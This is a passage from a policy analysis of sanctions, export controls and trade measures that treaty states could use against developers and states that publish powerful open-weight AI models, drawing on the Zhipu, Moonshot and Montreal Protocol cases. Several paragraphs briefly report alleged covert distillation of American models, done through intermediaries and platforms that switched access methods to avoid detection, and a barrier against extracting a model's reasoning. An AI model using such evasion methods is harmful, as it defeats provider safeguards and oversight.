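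Businesses would lose cheap and adaptable software. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers pay for access through an API. As Uren notes, the House committees didn't work out what it costs companies to run open models themselves, so the real saving is uncertain. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". Some European manufacturers choose Chinese open models because they don't want to send critical data to OpenAI or Anthropic. A ban would force them to use weaker open models or send that data to those companies.

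Removing a model after companies have adopted it costs more than refusing it at the start. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies had bought because it was cheap and worked. Although a company can delete a model in seconds, it may need months to replace the software built around it. If officials expect to restrict a model, they should say so within days of its release, before companies depend on it.

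Treaty states can ban a model from government systems straight away, since doing so takes little effort and is easy to reverse. For private companies, states should usually let large hosts offer the model if those hosts keep logs, check who their customers are and block obvious attacks. A hosting ban makes sense if tests show a capability so dangerous that even supervised access is too risky, although determined users will still have copies.

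Any ban also needs an exemption for defenders, and governments should approve those defenders in advance, because a security team in the middle of an attack needs to start work within hours. DHS gave agencies 60 days just to request an exception to the DeepSeek order.

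## Sanctions on the developer

Restrictions at home don't stop the developer from training and publishing another model, so ministers will probably also ask about sanctions on the firm. Sanctions can punish the firm for this release, deter it and others from the next one, or remove the means of making it, but they can't recall the weights already published.

Before choosing a measure, officials should decide whether they want to punish the firm, deter developers from publishing, or remove the firm's means of developing more models. A punishment only has to harm the firm. For deterrence, developers have to know about the penalty in advance and be able to avoid it by not publishing. To remove the firm's means, officials have to take away its chips, computing services, money or staff, which can work even on a firm that no penalty would deter.

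A firm that gives its model away can still lose sales to sanctions. Moonshot AI also sells access to its models, and Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026) lists its prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. But a firm that publishes for prestige or with state funding has fewer sales at risk than an ordinary exporter.

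### What each measure does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the best-known trade blacklist, the Entity List. A listing works in three steps:

1. A committee of officials from several departments votes. According to the Federal Register (2025), a majority can add a firm, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.
2. Anyone who wants to send the firm goods, software or technology covered by American export law then needs a licence, which BIS normally refuses.
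3. For goods made outside the United States, the effect depends on the entry. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a mark called Footnote 4 extends the licence requirement to many foreign goods made with American technology. The most advanced AI chips need a licence anyway under a separate worldwide rule.

The list restricts only what a firm receives, so Americans can still download a listed firm's models and pay for its services. The firm can also download American open-weight models, because US export law does not cover published information. Even the AI export rule of January 2025, which the government later scrapped, applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

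An asset freeze goes further. American banks and companies must block any of the firm's property that they hold, and Americans may not do business with the firm. It loses its American customers, most payments in dollars, and any share of revenue from American companies that host its models. The freeze would do little harm to a firm that keeps its money in Chinese banks and sells mostly in China.

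Governments can also penalise third parties that deal with the developer. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and within months several large Chinese banks were refusing Russian payments. For an AI developer, the obvious third party is the company that rents it chips. On 23 November 2026, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary. Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and others about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba called the listing a mistake. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so the developers that rented through it had two years to train on those chips.

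Penalties on third parties annoy allies. Since 1996, European Union law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions of this kind.

Travel bans keep named people out of the party states. They inconvenience executives who raise money or recruit abroad, but Beijing already limits some of this travel. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. A ban on ordinary researchers could help the developer keep them by making it harder for them to take jobs in party states. A better policy would ban owners and executives but offer visas to researchers who resign.

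Excluding a developer from stock markets matters only if it needs foreign capital. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company already on the Entity List, shortly before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime delayed the sale by about two weeks and raised roughly $740 million, much of it from Chinese state-backed funds. Since January 2025 the Treasury has also banned most private American investment in Chinese firms that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, though the ban exempts publicly traded shares.

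Losing cloud services can do much more damage. In November, Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia after new American restrictions. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the deal would have bought 30 million chip-hours. A B300 running at a third of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 7.5 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so the deal would have supplied about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly eight times the central estimate for K3's training run.

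Developers can also lose access to the parties' models. Anthropic has refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025, but they can buy access through intermediaries. It has since added technical barriers, and Zhou describes one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Governments can restrict access by law. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it treated giving someone access to a model as an export, a position that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls novel. If the courts accept that position, a firm on the Entity List would need a licence to open an account. But losing access would matter less once a developer had overtaken the parties' frozen models.

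The table rates each measure against the three aims:

| Measure | Punishing this release | Deterring the next | Removing the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist | Weak, unless the firm needs imported goods | Weak if the firm is already listed | Partial, since other suppliers may exist |
| Asset freeze | Strong for a firm with foreign customers | Strong for the same firms | Weak |
| Penalties on third parties | Strong | Strong if banks and hosts take them seriously | Strong for a firm that rents chips abroad |
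| Travel bans | Weak | Weak | None, and they may keep staff at the firm |
| Exclusion from stock markets | Depends on its plans to sell shares | Some effect before a share sale | Weak where domestic capital is plentiful |
| Loss of cloud services and accounts | Strong for a firm that depends on them | Strong for the same firms | The strongest of the six, until the firm finds substitutes |

### Zhipu on the Entity List

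Zhipu (Z.ai) provides the longest record of how blacklisting affects a developer of open models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu and its affiliates, ten entities in all, to the Entity List on 15 January 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, no Chinese language-model company had been on the list before. BIS's stated reason, in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), was that the ten entities had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research.

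Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* quotes the company's claim to have "all the core tech it needs", but a company in that position would say this whether or not it was true. In *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), MLex expected the listing to hurt business confidence and work with foreign partners.

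Zhipu raised money easily. TechCentral (2025) reported that it had raised about $410 million the month before the sanctions listing. In March 2025, state-backed funds in three Chinese cities invested another 1.8 billion yuan, about $250 million. In January 2026, it sold shares in Hong Kong and raised around $560 million. Some foreign partners also seem to have been willing to work with it, since by June 2025 OpenAI had warned that Zhipu had offices in the Middle East, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia.

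Zhipu's models also kept improving. It published GLM-5 in February 2026, a year after the listing. The model has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost seven times the MIRI draft's cap. GLM-5.2 and later GLM-5.3 each led the open-weight models on cyber tests for a time. Hugging Face broke no rule when it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July.

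The listing did hinder Zhipu. Chinese firms were already barred from buying the best American chips, but in early 2025 unlisted firms could still buy the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Listed firms needed a licence to buy it. Zhipu also had to put more work into Huawei's Ascend chips, and in January 2026 it said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on them. That work takes engineers away from improving models, though it makes Zhipu harder to sanction in future.

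Nobody can observe how Zhipu would have done if it had not been blacklisted. Its latest release has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Moonshot's K3, and Moonshot is not blacklisted. The blacklisting may explain some of that gap, but the two firms also chose different designs and had different access to rented chips.

Zhipu ran into trouble in late 2026 for reasons other than sanctions on the company. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, quotes an unnamed source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The source added that new limits on renting American chips abroad could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4,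 which is built on an existing model.

The blacklist left Zhipu able to train models, and limits on particular inputs seem to have constrained it more in a few months than the listing did in nearly two years. The case is weaker evidence about deterrence, because BIS listed Zhipu for military research and the company could not have got off the list by keeping its weights private.

### The accusation against Moonshot

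On 22 July 2026, five days before Moonshot published K3's weights, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of theft. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

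On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in a post that "Open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He said explicitly that firms could face sanctions and Entity List designations if their covert distillation amounted to theft.

Moonshot denied distilling Fable 5, telling China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim. One pseudonymous commentator argued that K3 was already in internal testing in April or May, before Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5. The June export restrictions also cut most foreign users off from Fable for nearly three weeks. Moonshot would have had little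 time to distill Fable, but a developer can add distilled examples late in post-training, so the dates don't rule it out.

In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. In November one of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Anthropic is a competitor and the Reuters source is anonymous, but the two accounts together make it likely that Moonshot distilled American models at some point. The narrower claim about Fable and K3 has not been publicly proven.

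No sanctions on Moonshot appear to have followed by early December. According to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the November action against Megaspeed and Apex, and that action concerned chips.

The United States imposed sanctions over AI secrets once in this period, against a different target. On 19 October it used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act to sanction five entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded the Chinese company Zhisuan. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that a jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the terms for one of the five, a venture capital fund. The terms block its property, ban all dealings except imports of goods, and restrict loans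 from American banks. A government can therefore sanction a firm's investors as well as the firm.

The Ding case rested on stolen documents and a criminal trial. A developer that distils a model pays for its answers or obtains them through false accounts, and those answers are doubtful as trade secrets. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a bill proposed in June, would avoid this question. It defines a "model extraction attack" as using a closed American model without authorisation to train or improve another. The Commerce Department would publish a list of offenders, officials would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze the assets of those identified.

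Distillation appeals to sanctions officials as grounds for a penalty because it is a wrong they can punish. But a treaty that sanctioned developers only for distillation would miss any that trained from scratch, as Mistral says it did, and the penalty would be the same whether or not the developer published the weights.

### What international law allows

International lawyers distinguish retorsion from countermeasures. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as refusing visas or ending trade that no treaty protects. A countermeasure, such as suspending a right that a treaty guarantees, would normally be unlawful, and a state may use one only in response to another state's breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the generally accepted rules in 2001. Article 49 of those rules allows countermeasures only to make the other state comply with its obligations, not to punish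 it.

Since a non-party has no treaty duty to breach, the treaty states may generally use only retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Most of the measures above can qualify if no other treaty forbids them. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found that customary law did not oblige the United States to keep trading with Nicaragua, but that its embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. Officials therefore need to check each measure against their existing agreements. China has investment treaties with almost every EU member, and a Chinese developer could bring a claim under one of them if a European government froze its assets.

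The parties could take countermeasures if the outsider had promised in writing to stop such releases and then broke that promise. They might also argue that a state violates its duty not to let its territory be used to harm others when it knowingly lets a firm publish a tool for attacks. The International Court of Justice recognised that duty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, but no court has applied it to published software. The UN Security Council could impose sanctions that bind every member state, but China, France and the United States each have a veto, which rules this out in cases A, B and C.

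The target can use retorsion too. On 22 June 2026 China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies after Washington expanded a list of Chinese military companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names two rare-earth producers among the ten. A week after the Ding sanctions, China's commerce ministry published draft rules for punishing foreigners who steal Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) lists bans on investment, trade and entry to China among the penalties. A treaty state with companies in China should expect similar retaliation.

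### The Berman Amendment

The president freezes foreign assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act's exemption for informational materials, known as the Berman Amendment, helped block the TikTok restrictions in 2020. Enacted in 1988, it prevents the president from restricting imports or exports of these materials, directly or indirectly. Congress extended it to every format and medium in 1994. The exemption lists films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds among its examples.

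No court has decided whether model weights qualify for the exemption. The argument that they do is that weights are information in a fixed file, and the law covers any medium. But the law's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to, whereas people use a model to do work, as they do with software. Treasury regulations already exclude some software exports from the exemption.

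Those regulations also limit the exemption to material that is already complete at the time of the transaction. On that reading, an American could probably download K3's published weights even if the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets. Paying Moonshot to run the model or train a custom version would be illegal, because the firm would be supplying a service or making something new.

The Treasury has faced a similar problem with published code. In August 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, after North Korean hackers used it. GitHub removed the source code. The Treasury then clarified that Americans could still copy and discuss the code, but not use the service. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the parts of the program nobody could change or control were not "property", so the emergency powers did not cover them. The Treasury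 lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because Moonshot may still hold copyright in K3, but Moonshot has no more control over existing copies than the programmers had over Tornado Cash.

The Entity List is based on a different statute, so the amendment doesn't affect it. Congress could pass a law without the exemption, but that law would still have to survive a free-speech challenge.

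### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, is the standard count of how often sanctions succeed. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning states got what they wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts a result of 9 or more as a success. Sanctions succeeded in 70 of 204 cases, or 34%. The rate was 51% when the goal was a modest change of policy and 30% when it was a major change outside the military and regime-change categories.

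Robert Pape thought such figures far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4%. He judged that force had decided 18 of the others, that the target had made no real concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear.

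Much of the disagreement is over what to count. Pape left out trade disputes because he wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war. Asking a firm to delay a release looks more like a trade dispute than an attempt to reverse an invasion, so a 4% success rate is probably too low for that request. That figure may be about right for forcing Beijing to accept a cap. Both counts cover pressure on governments, so they are only a rough guide to what a company would do.

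Later research found that counting only the sanctions that states impose misses many successes. Daniel Drezner, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), found that targets of American pressure often gave in when sanctions were only threatened, and tended to concede more then than after sanctions were imposed. Targets that fear sanctions enough concede early, so those that let sanctions begin mostly expect to withstand them. T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi (2014) have since assembled 1,412 cases of threatened and imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005, which lets researchers study both.

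Moonshot published K3 on schedule, five days after Bessent threatened sanctions. This was a poor test of whether such threats deter publication, because he had threatened sanctions for theft, not for publication, and Moonshot had little time to reconsider. But if Washington leaves a threat unfulfilled for months, its next one will be less believable.

The threat of sanctions deters a firm only if the loss it expects from them exceeds its gain from publishing. Suppose a firm expects to gain $200 million by publishing, and sanctions would cost it $500 million. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 40%, because 40% of $500 million is $200 million. If an earlier blacklisting has already caused $400 million of that loss, new sanctions would add only $100 million, and publishing would still be profitable even if they were certain. Zhipu is close to this position with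 respect to the Entity List, since it is already listed. The treaty states would therefore do better to keep some measures in reserve than to impose everything after the first release.

Treaty members also need to be able to lift sanctions. A firm that expects to stay on a list for ever gains nothing by changing its behaviour, and firms on the US Entity List can reasonably expect this because removal requires a unanimous vote. A treaty could create its own list, with published compute and capability thresholds for adding a firm. Each listing could expire automatically after, say, two years in which the firm releases no other model above those thresholds.

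Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked better against friends than against adversaries. In case A, Mistral has customers and investors in countries that would probably be parties, so a credible threat of sanctions might change its plans, though France and the European Union would object. In case B, a Chinese developer that rents foreign chips is more vulnerable than one with Huawei chips and state funding. In case C, the parties could shut an American firm such as OpenAI out of their markets, which would cost it a lot of revenue, but they couldn't cut it off from dollars or American cloud companies.

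## Trade measures and chip denial against the releasing state

The parties can also put pressure on the country where the developer works by refusing to trade with it. The MIRI draft does this mainly with chips. Under its Article VI, parties refuse by default to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties, and the treaty's technical body must authorise any exception. Sales of AI chips between parties are allowed by default, but sales of chip-making equipment need the governing council's consent even between parties. Scher and colleagues explain that a state could otherwise join, build a factory and then leave, and that a factory can produce AI chips for many years, while the chips themselves are useful for only a few.

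The draft also covers other advanced chips, defined as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. The industry introduced that technology around 2011, so the definition includes the main chips in phones, laptops and many cars. Parties may sell these chips to a non-party only with permission, and the technical body tracks each sale. This gives the parties leverage over the outsider's whole economy as well as its AI developers.

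Under the draft, non-parties could still rent AI chips located in party states, because inspectors would check that nobody used those chips to break the cap. Scher and colleagues say that the parties could go further and ban non-parties from renting chips or using AI models remotely. A rental ban adds little if the monitoring works, and it means the parties can't threaten to cut off rentals later. The American restrictions of November 2026 are different, since no treaty inspectors watch the chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. A ban on remote use of the parties' models would make distillation harder, but it would also send the outsider's businesses to their local developer, which might be the firm that published the model.

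### How long an outsider could carry on

Refusing to sell chips does nothing about the chips an outsider already has. At the speed assumed earlier for Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia, one Nvidia B300 performs about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a 100-day training run needs roughly this many chips:

| Training compute | B300 chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's cap) | 150 |
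| 10^25 FLOP (about the central estimate for Kimi K3) | 1,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | 150,000 |

In case A, chip denial would stop new supplies to France almost at once, because France has no factory that makes advanced AI chips. But in June 2025, Mistral and Nvidia announced plans for a French data centre with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If those chips are about as fast as B300s, they could train a model of K3's size in about nine days. If a tenth of them failed each year, about 10,600 would still be working after five years.

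France's membership of the European Union also complicates trade measures against it. Goods move freely between EU countries, and EU law leaves trade policy to the Union, so if Germany and the Netherlands joined the treaty without France, they could not easily stop their companies from selling to French customers. The United States can aim tariffs at particular EU countries, as it did in 2019 with wine from France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom (then still a member). But since 2023, EU law has allowed joint retaliation when another country uses trade to coerce a member.

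China, the outsider in case B, makes its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At a third of its peak speed, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. Training another K3 in that time would take about 4,300 of these chips, or 2% of Kessler's figure. Training a 10^27 FLOP model would take more than 400,000, over two years of output at that rate.

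The parties could slow China's chip production by cutting off its suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and that two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The United States and its allies already withhold the best of both from China, so a treaty would mostly extend these restrictions to older machines, spare parts and repairs. Chinese factories could probably keep making chips for months or years with what they have.

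Chip denial would take longest to have any effect in case C. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer performance in its global dataset. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. The parties could refuse to sell ASML's machines to American factories, but ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping ASML's production.

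Better training methods would make the outsider's chips more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose an outsider gets no new chips for two years, loses a tenth of its chips each year, and keeps up with that trend. Its remaining chips could then train a model as capable as one that would take about seven times its present computing power to train with today's methods (0.81 × 9 ≈ 7.3).

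Chip denial therefore can't take effect soon enough to prevent another release like K3 in any of the three cases. It could prevent or delay models that need a hundred times as much compute, which matters more if the treaty's purpose is to stop superintelligence.

### Trade limits in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty that restricts trade with outsiders. The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. The current text, on UNEP's *Article 4* page (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), covers four kinds of trade:

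- Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993.
- They then had to list products that contain the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-parties.
- They had to consider the same for products made with the chemicals but not containing them.
- They promised to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals.

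The second ban covered products including car air conditioners, refrigerators, aerosols and fire extinguishers. The parties never adopted the third. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that CFCs often left no detectable trace in a finished circuit board, and that looking for one would have cost far more than it was worth. A compute treaty would have the same difficulty, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but can't tell whether an engineer used K3 to design a washing machine.

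The protocol also gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. From 1993, any CFCs that a party exported to a non-party counted towards the exporter's own consumption limit. If a compute treaty set national allowances as well as a cap on each model, it could copy this rule by counting any computing power that a party's companies rent to outsiders towards that party's allowance.

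About 30 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol when it took effect in January 1989. By September 1997, 163 had, and ratification became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The policy analyst Duncan Brack concluded in a 1996 study that the trade rules had contributed significantly to attracting members. South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined to protect its exports.

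Countries had incentives to join besides the import ban. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in June 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund that would pay their extra costs. The fund had $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus another $80 million for the accession of India and China. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* gives China's date of joining as 14 June 1991, about a year after the agreement on the fund and a year and a half after the import ban began. Either the ban or the fund could explain that timing, and China had made money a condition of joining.

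Countries gave up less by joining the Montreal Protocol than they had expected, because substitutes made the cuts in CFCs affordable. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years. Dugoua (2021) records that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade as technology changed rapidly.

The OECD found it hard to separate the effect of the trade rules from those of the fund and the other measures, and statistical work has not settled the matter. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries which liberalised trade ratified later amendments to the protocol faster. But that finding concerns the rewards of open trade rather than the threat of a ban, and countries that open their markets may be more willing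 to join treaties anyway. The trade rules probably helped, mainly with countries that exported a lot to the parties and had no strong reason to keep making CFCs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules and restricts trade in the more dangerous ones more tightly. Parties may not send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, to any non-party. Since April 2000 they also may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, including thiodiglycol, which is used in inks but can be turned into mustard gas. Non-parties can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which have large industrial uses, if their governments certify that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes and will not be resold.

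These limits helped persuade the United States to ratify. American chemical companies supported the convention and warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if their country stayed out. Critics thought this figure was much too high. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits have had less influence on countries that stay out for military reasons. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. A government that publishes models to help its exporters might respond to trade limits as American chemical companies did, but one that sees AI as essential to its security may behave more like the holdouts.

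### When penalties persuade an outsider to join

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett examines why the Montreal rules might have worked. He argues that a trade penalty has to be severe enough to change an outsider's mind and credible, meaning the parties would really apply it. Severity depends on how many countries take part, and credibility depends on whether those countries are better off applying the penalty than ignoring the outsider.

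Suppose a state gains 20 from staying outside the treaty, and each party that penalises it reduces that benefit by 3. It stays outside when there are six parties, because its loss is only 18, but joins when a seventh raises the loss to 21. If several states are outside, the seventh party's accession can lead them to join one after another, because each new member also penalises those still outside. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) calls membership a strategic complement when one state's joining gives others more reason to join.

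Suppose that penalising the outsider costs each party 1 in lost trade. No party bears this cost if the threat alone persuades the outsider to join, but the outsider may hold out to see whether the parties lose patience. If exactly seven parties are applying the penalties, each knows that the pressure will fall to 18 and fail if it drops out, so it will keep going if it expects the outsider's membership to be worth more than 1. If there are eight, any one of them can drop out and leave the pressure at 21, which is still enough, so each has a reason to let the other seven bear the cost.

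An outsider that expects this will discount the threat. If it thinks each party has only an 80% chance of applying the penalty, the expected cost is 2.4 per party, and the treaty needs nine parties instead of seven to deter it.

Barrett's solution is to choose penalties that benefit the countries applying them. When a CFC producer could move to a non-party and export from there, a party that banned those imports protected its own industry as well as the ozone layer. In the example, if a ban costs a party 1 but keeps business worth 2 from moving abroad, the party gains 1 whether or not the others act.

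A party would gain in the same way by restricting paid AI services from outside the treaty, since its own developers would keep the customers. But when a party bans chip sales, the exporting company loses money while every party shares the benefit. When the United States restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The parties should therefore agree in advance to compensate the few countries that give up most of the trade, or those countries will have a strong incentive to grant exceptions.

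Chip denial also has little effect until every important supplier joins, whereas each party in the example adds to the total penalty. If four of five suppliers stop selling, the outsider can still buy from the fifth at a higher price. Once the fifth stops too, the effect is large. For AI chips, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands therefore matter more than dozens of countries that make none.

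Adding members may not help if it also raises the reward for staying outside. In the example, an eighth party raises the penalty by 3. But if that party's laboratories were strong competitors, and removing them from the competition is worth 4 to the outsider, the outsider becomes less willing to join. This could easily happen in case B once the American laboratories stopped advancing.

### Nordhaus's climate club

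In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus estimated how large a trade penalty a climate treaty would need. He divided the world into 15 regions, each of which could join a club or stay out. Members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%.

In William Nordhaus's model of climate clubs, the only clubs that were stable without a tariff did almost nothing about emissions. A tariff of roughly 2 to 3% was enough to bring in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25, and about 5% was enough at $50. At $100, even a 10% tariff left many regions outside. Tariffs based only on the carbon emitted in making each product worked poorly because they covered too little trade.

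These results suggest that a strict compute cap needs heavier penalties than a loose one, because members give up more under it. A cap of 10^27 FLOP might need only mild pressure, at least at first, while the MIRI draft's cap would need a lot. The results also suggest that a small tariff on everything could do more than a complete ban on a narrow range of AI products.

Nordhaus's tariff percentages don't carry over to AI. Economists can estimate what joining his climate club costs a country, but nobody knows what a lead in AI is worth to a government. The United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China in 2024, so a 3% tariff would have come to about $13 billion. China's government might well accept that to keep its AI industry free of a cap.

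He also assumes that outsiders won't retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. In April 2025 the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China raised its own to 125% and restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, weapons and chip-making machines. Within about five weeks, both governments had cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. The treaty states in case B should expect the same response and stockpile critical materials before announcing any penalty. In case C, the outsider would be the United States, one of the largest export markets for most of the parties.

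### World trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would normally forbid most of these measures. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a member must treat every other member's goods as well as those of its most favoured partner, and may not ban imports or exports without a recognised reason. China, France and the United States are all WTO members, and a compute treaty can't take away the trade rights of a state that hasn't joined it. The treaty's parties would therefore have to rely on one of the GATT's exceptions.

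Article XX allows measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, and measures that conserve natural resources. In the leading case on using it to influence other countries' policies, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a US ban on shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing boats protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that protecting turtles was a legitimate purpose. It still ruled against the United States, because the US had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants, and had insisted that others adopt essentially the American programme.

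The United States kept the ban but offered to negotiate with the affected countries and accepted different methods that protected turtles equally well. Malaysia challenged the revised ban and lost in 2001.

The parties to a compute treaty should make a serious offer to negotiate before they restrict trade, and should exempt any non-party that controls its developers equally well by its own means. The Montreal Protocol had such an exemption in Article 4, paragraph 8, under which the parties could allow trade with a non-party that met the protocol's limits and submitted data to prove it. The MIRI draft has no general exemption, although Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement under which Taiwan would accept inspections without joining.

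A ban on AI chips would have a reasonable chance of being allowed under the exception for human life, if the parties could show that milder measures would not work. A tariff on French wine or Chinese furniture would be much harder to defend, because it has no direct connection with the danger. Narrow measures are therefore the safest legally, but Nordhaus's results support broad ones.

Article XXI, the security exception, is wider. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain situations, including an emergency in international relations. Governments long argued that they alone could decide when it applied, but in 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed. That dispute concerned Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods passing through its territory, and the panel accepted that Russia and Ukraine were in an emergency.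 In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under the exception.

A single release of a model like K3 would probably not count as an emergency of that kind, but an attack that used the model might. The exception also covers goods that supply a military establishment, even indirectly, and AI chips fit that description better than most products do. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on them.

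A ruling might not change much. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. The EU and China have agreed to use arbitration instead, so in case B, China could get a binding decision against European parties but probably not against the United States.

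### What to offer a state that joins

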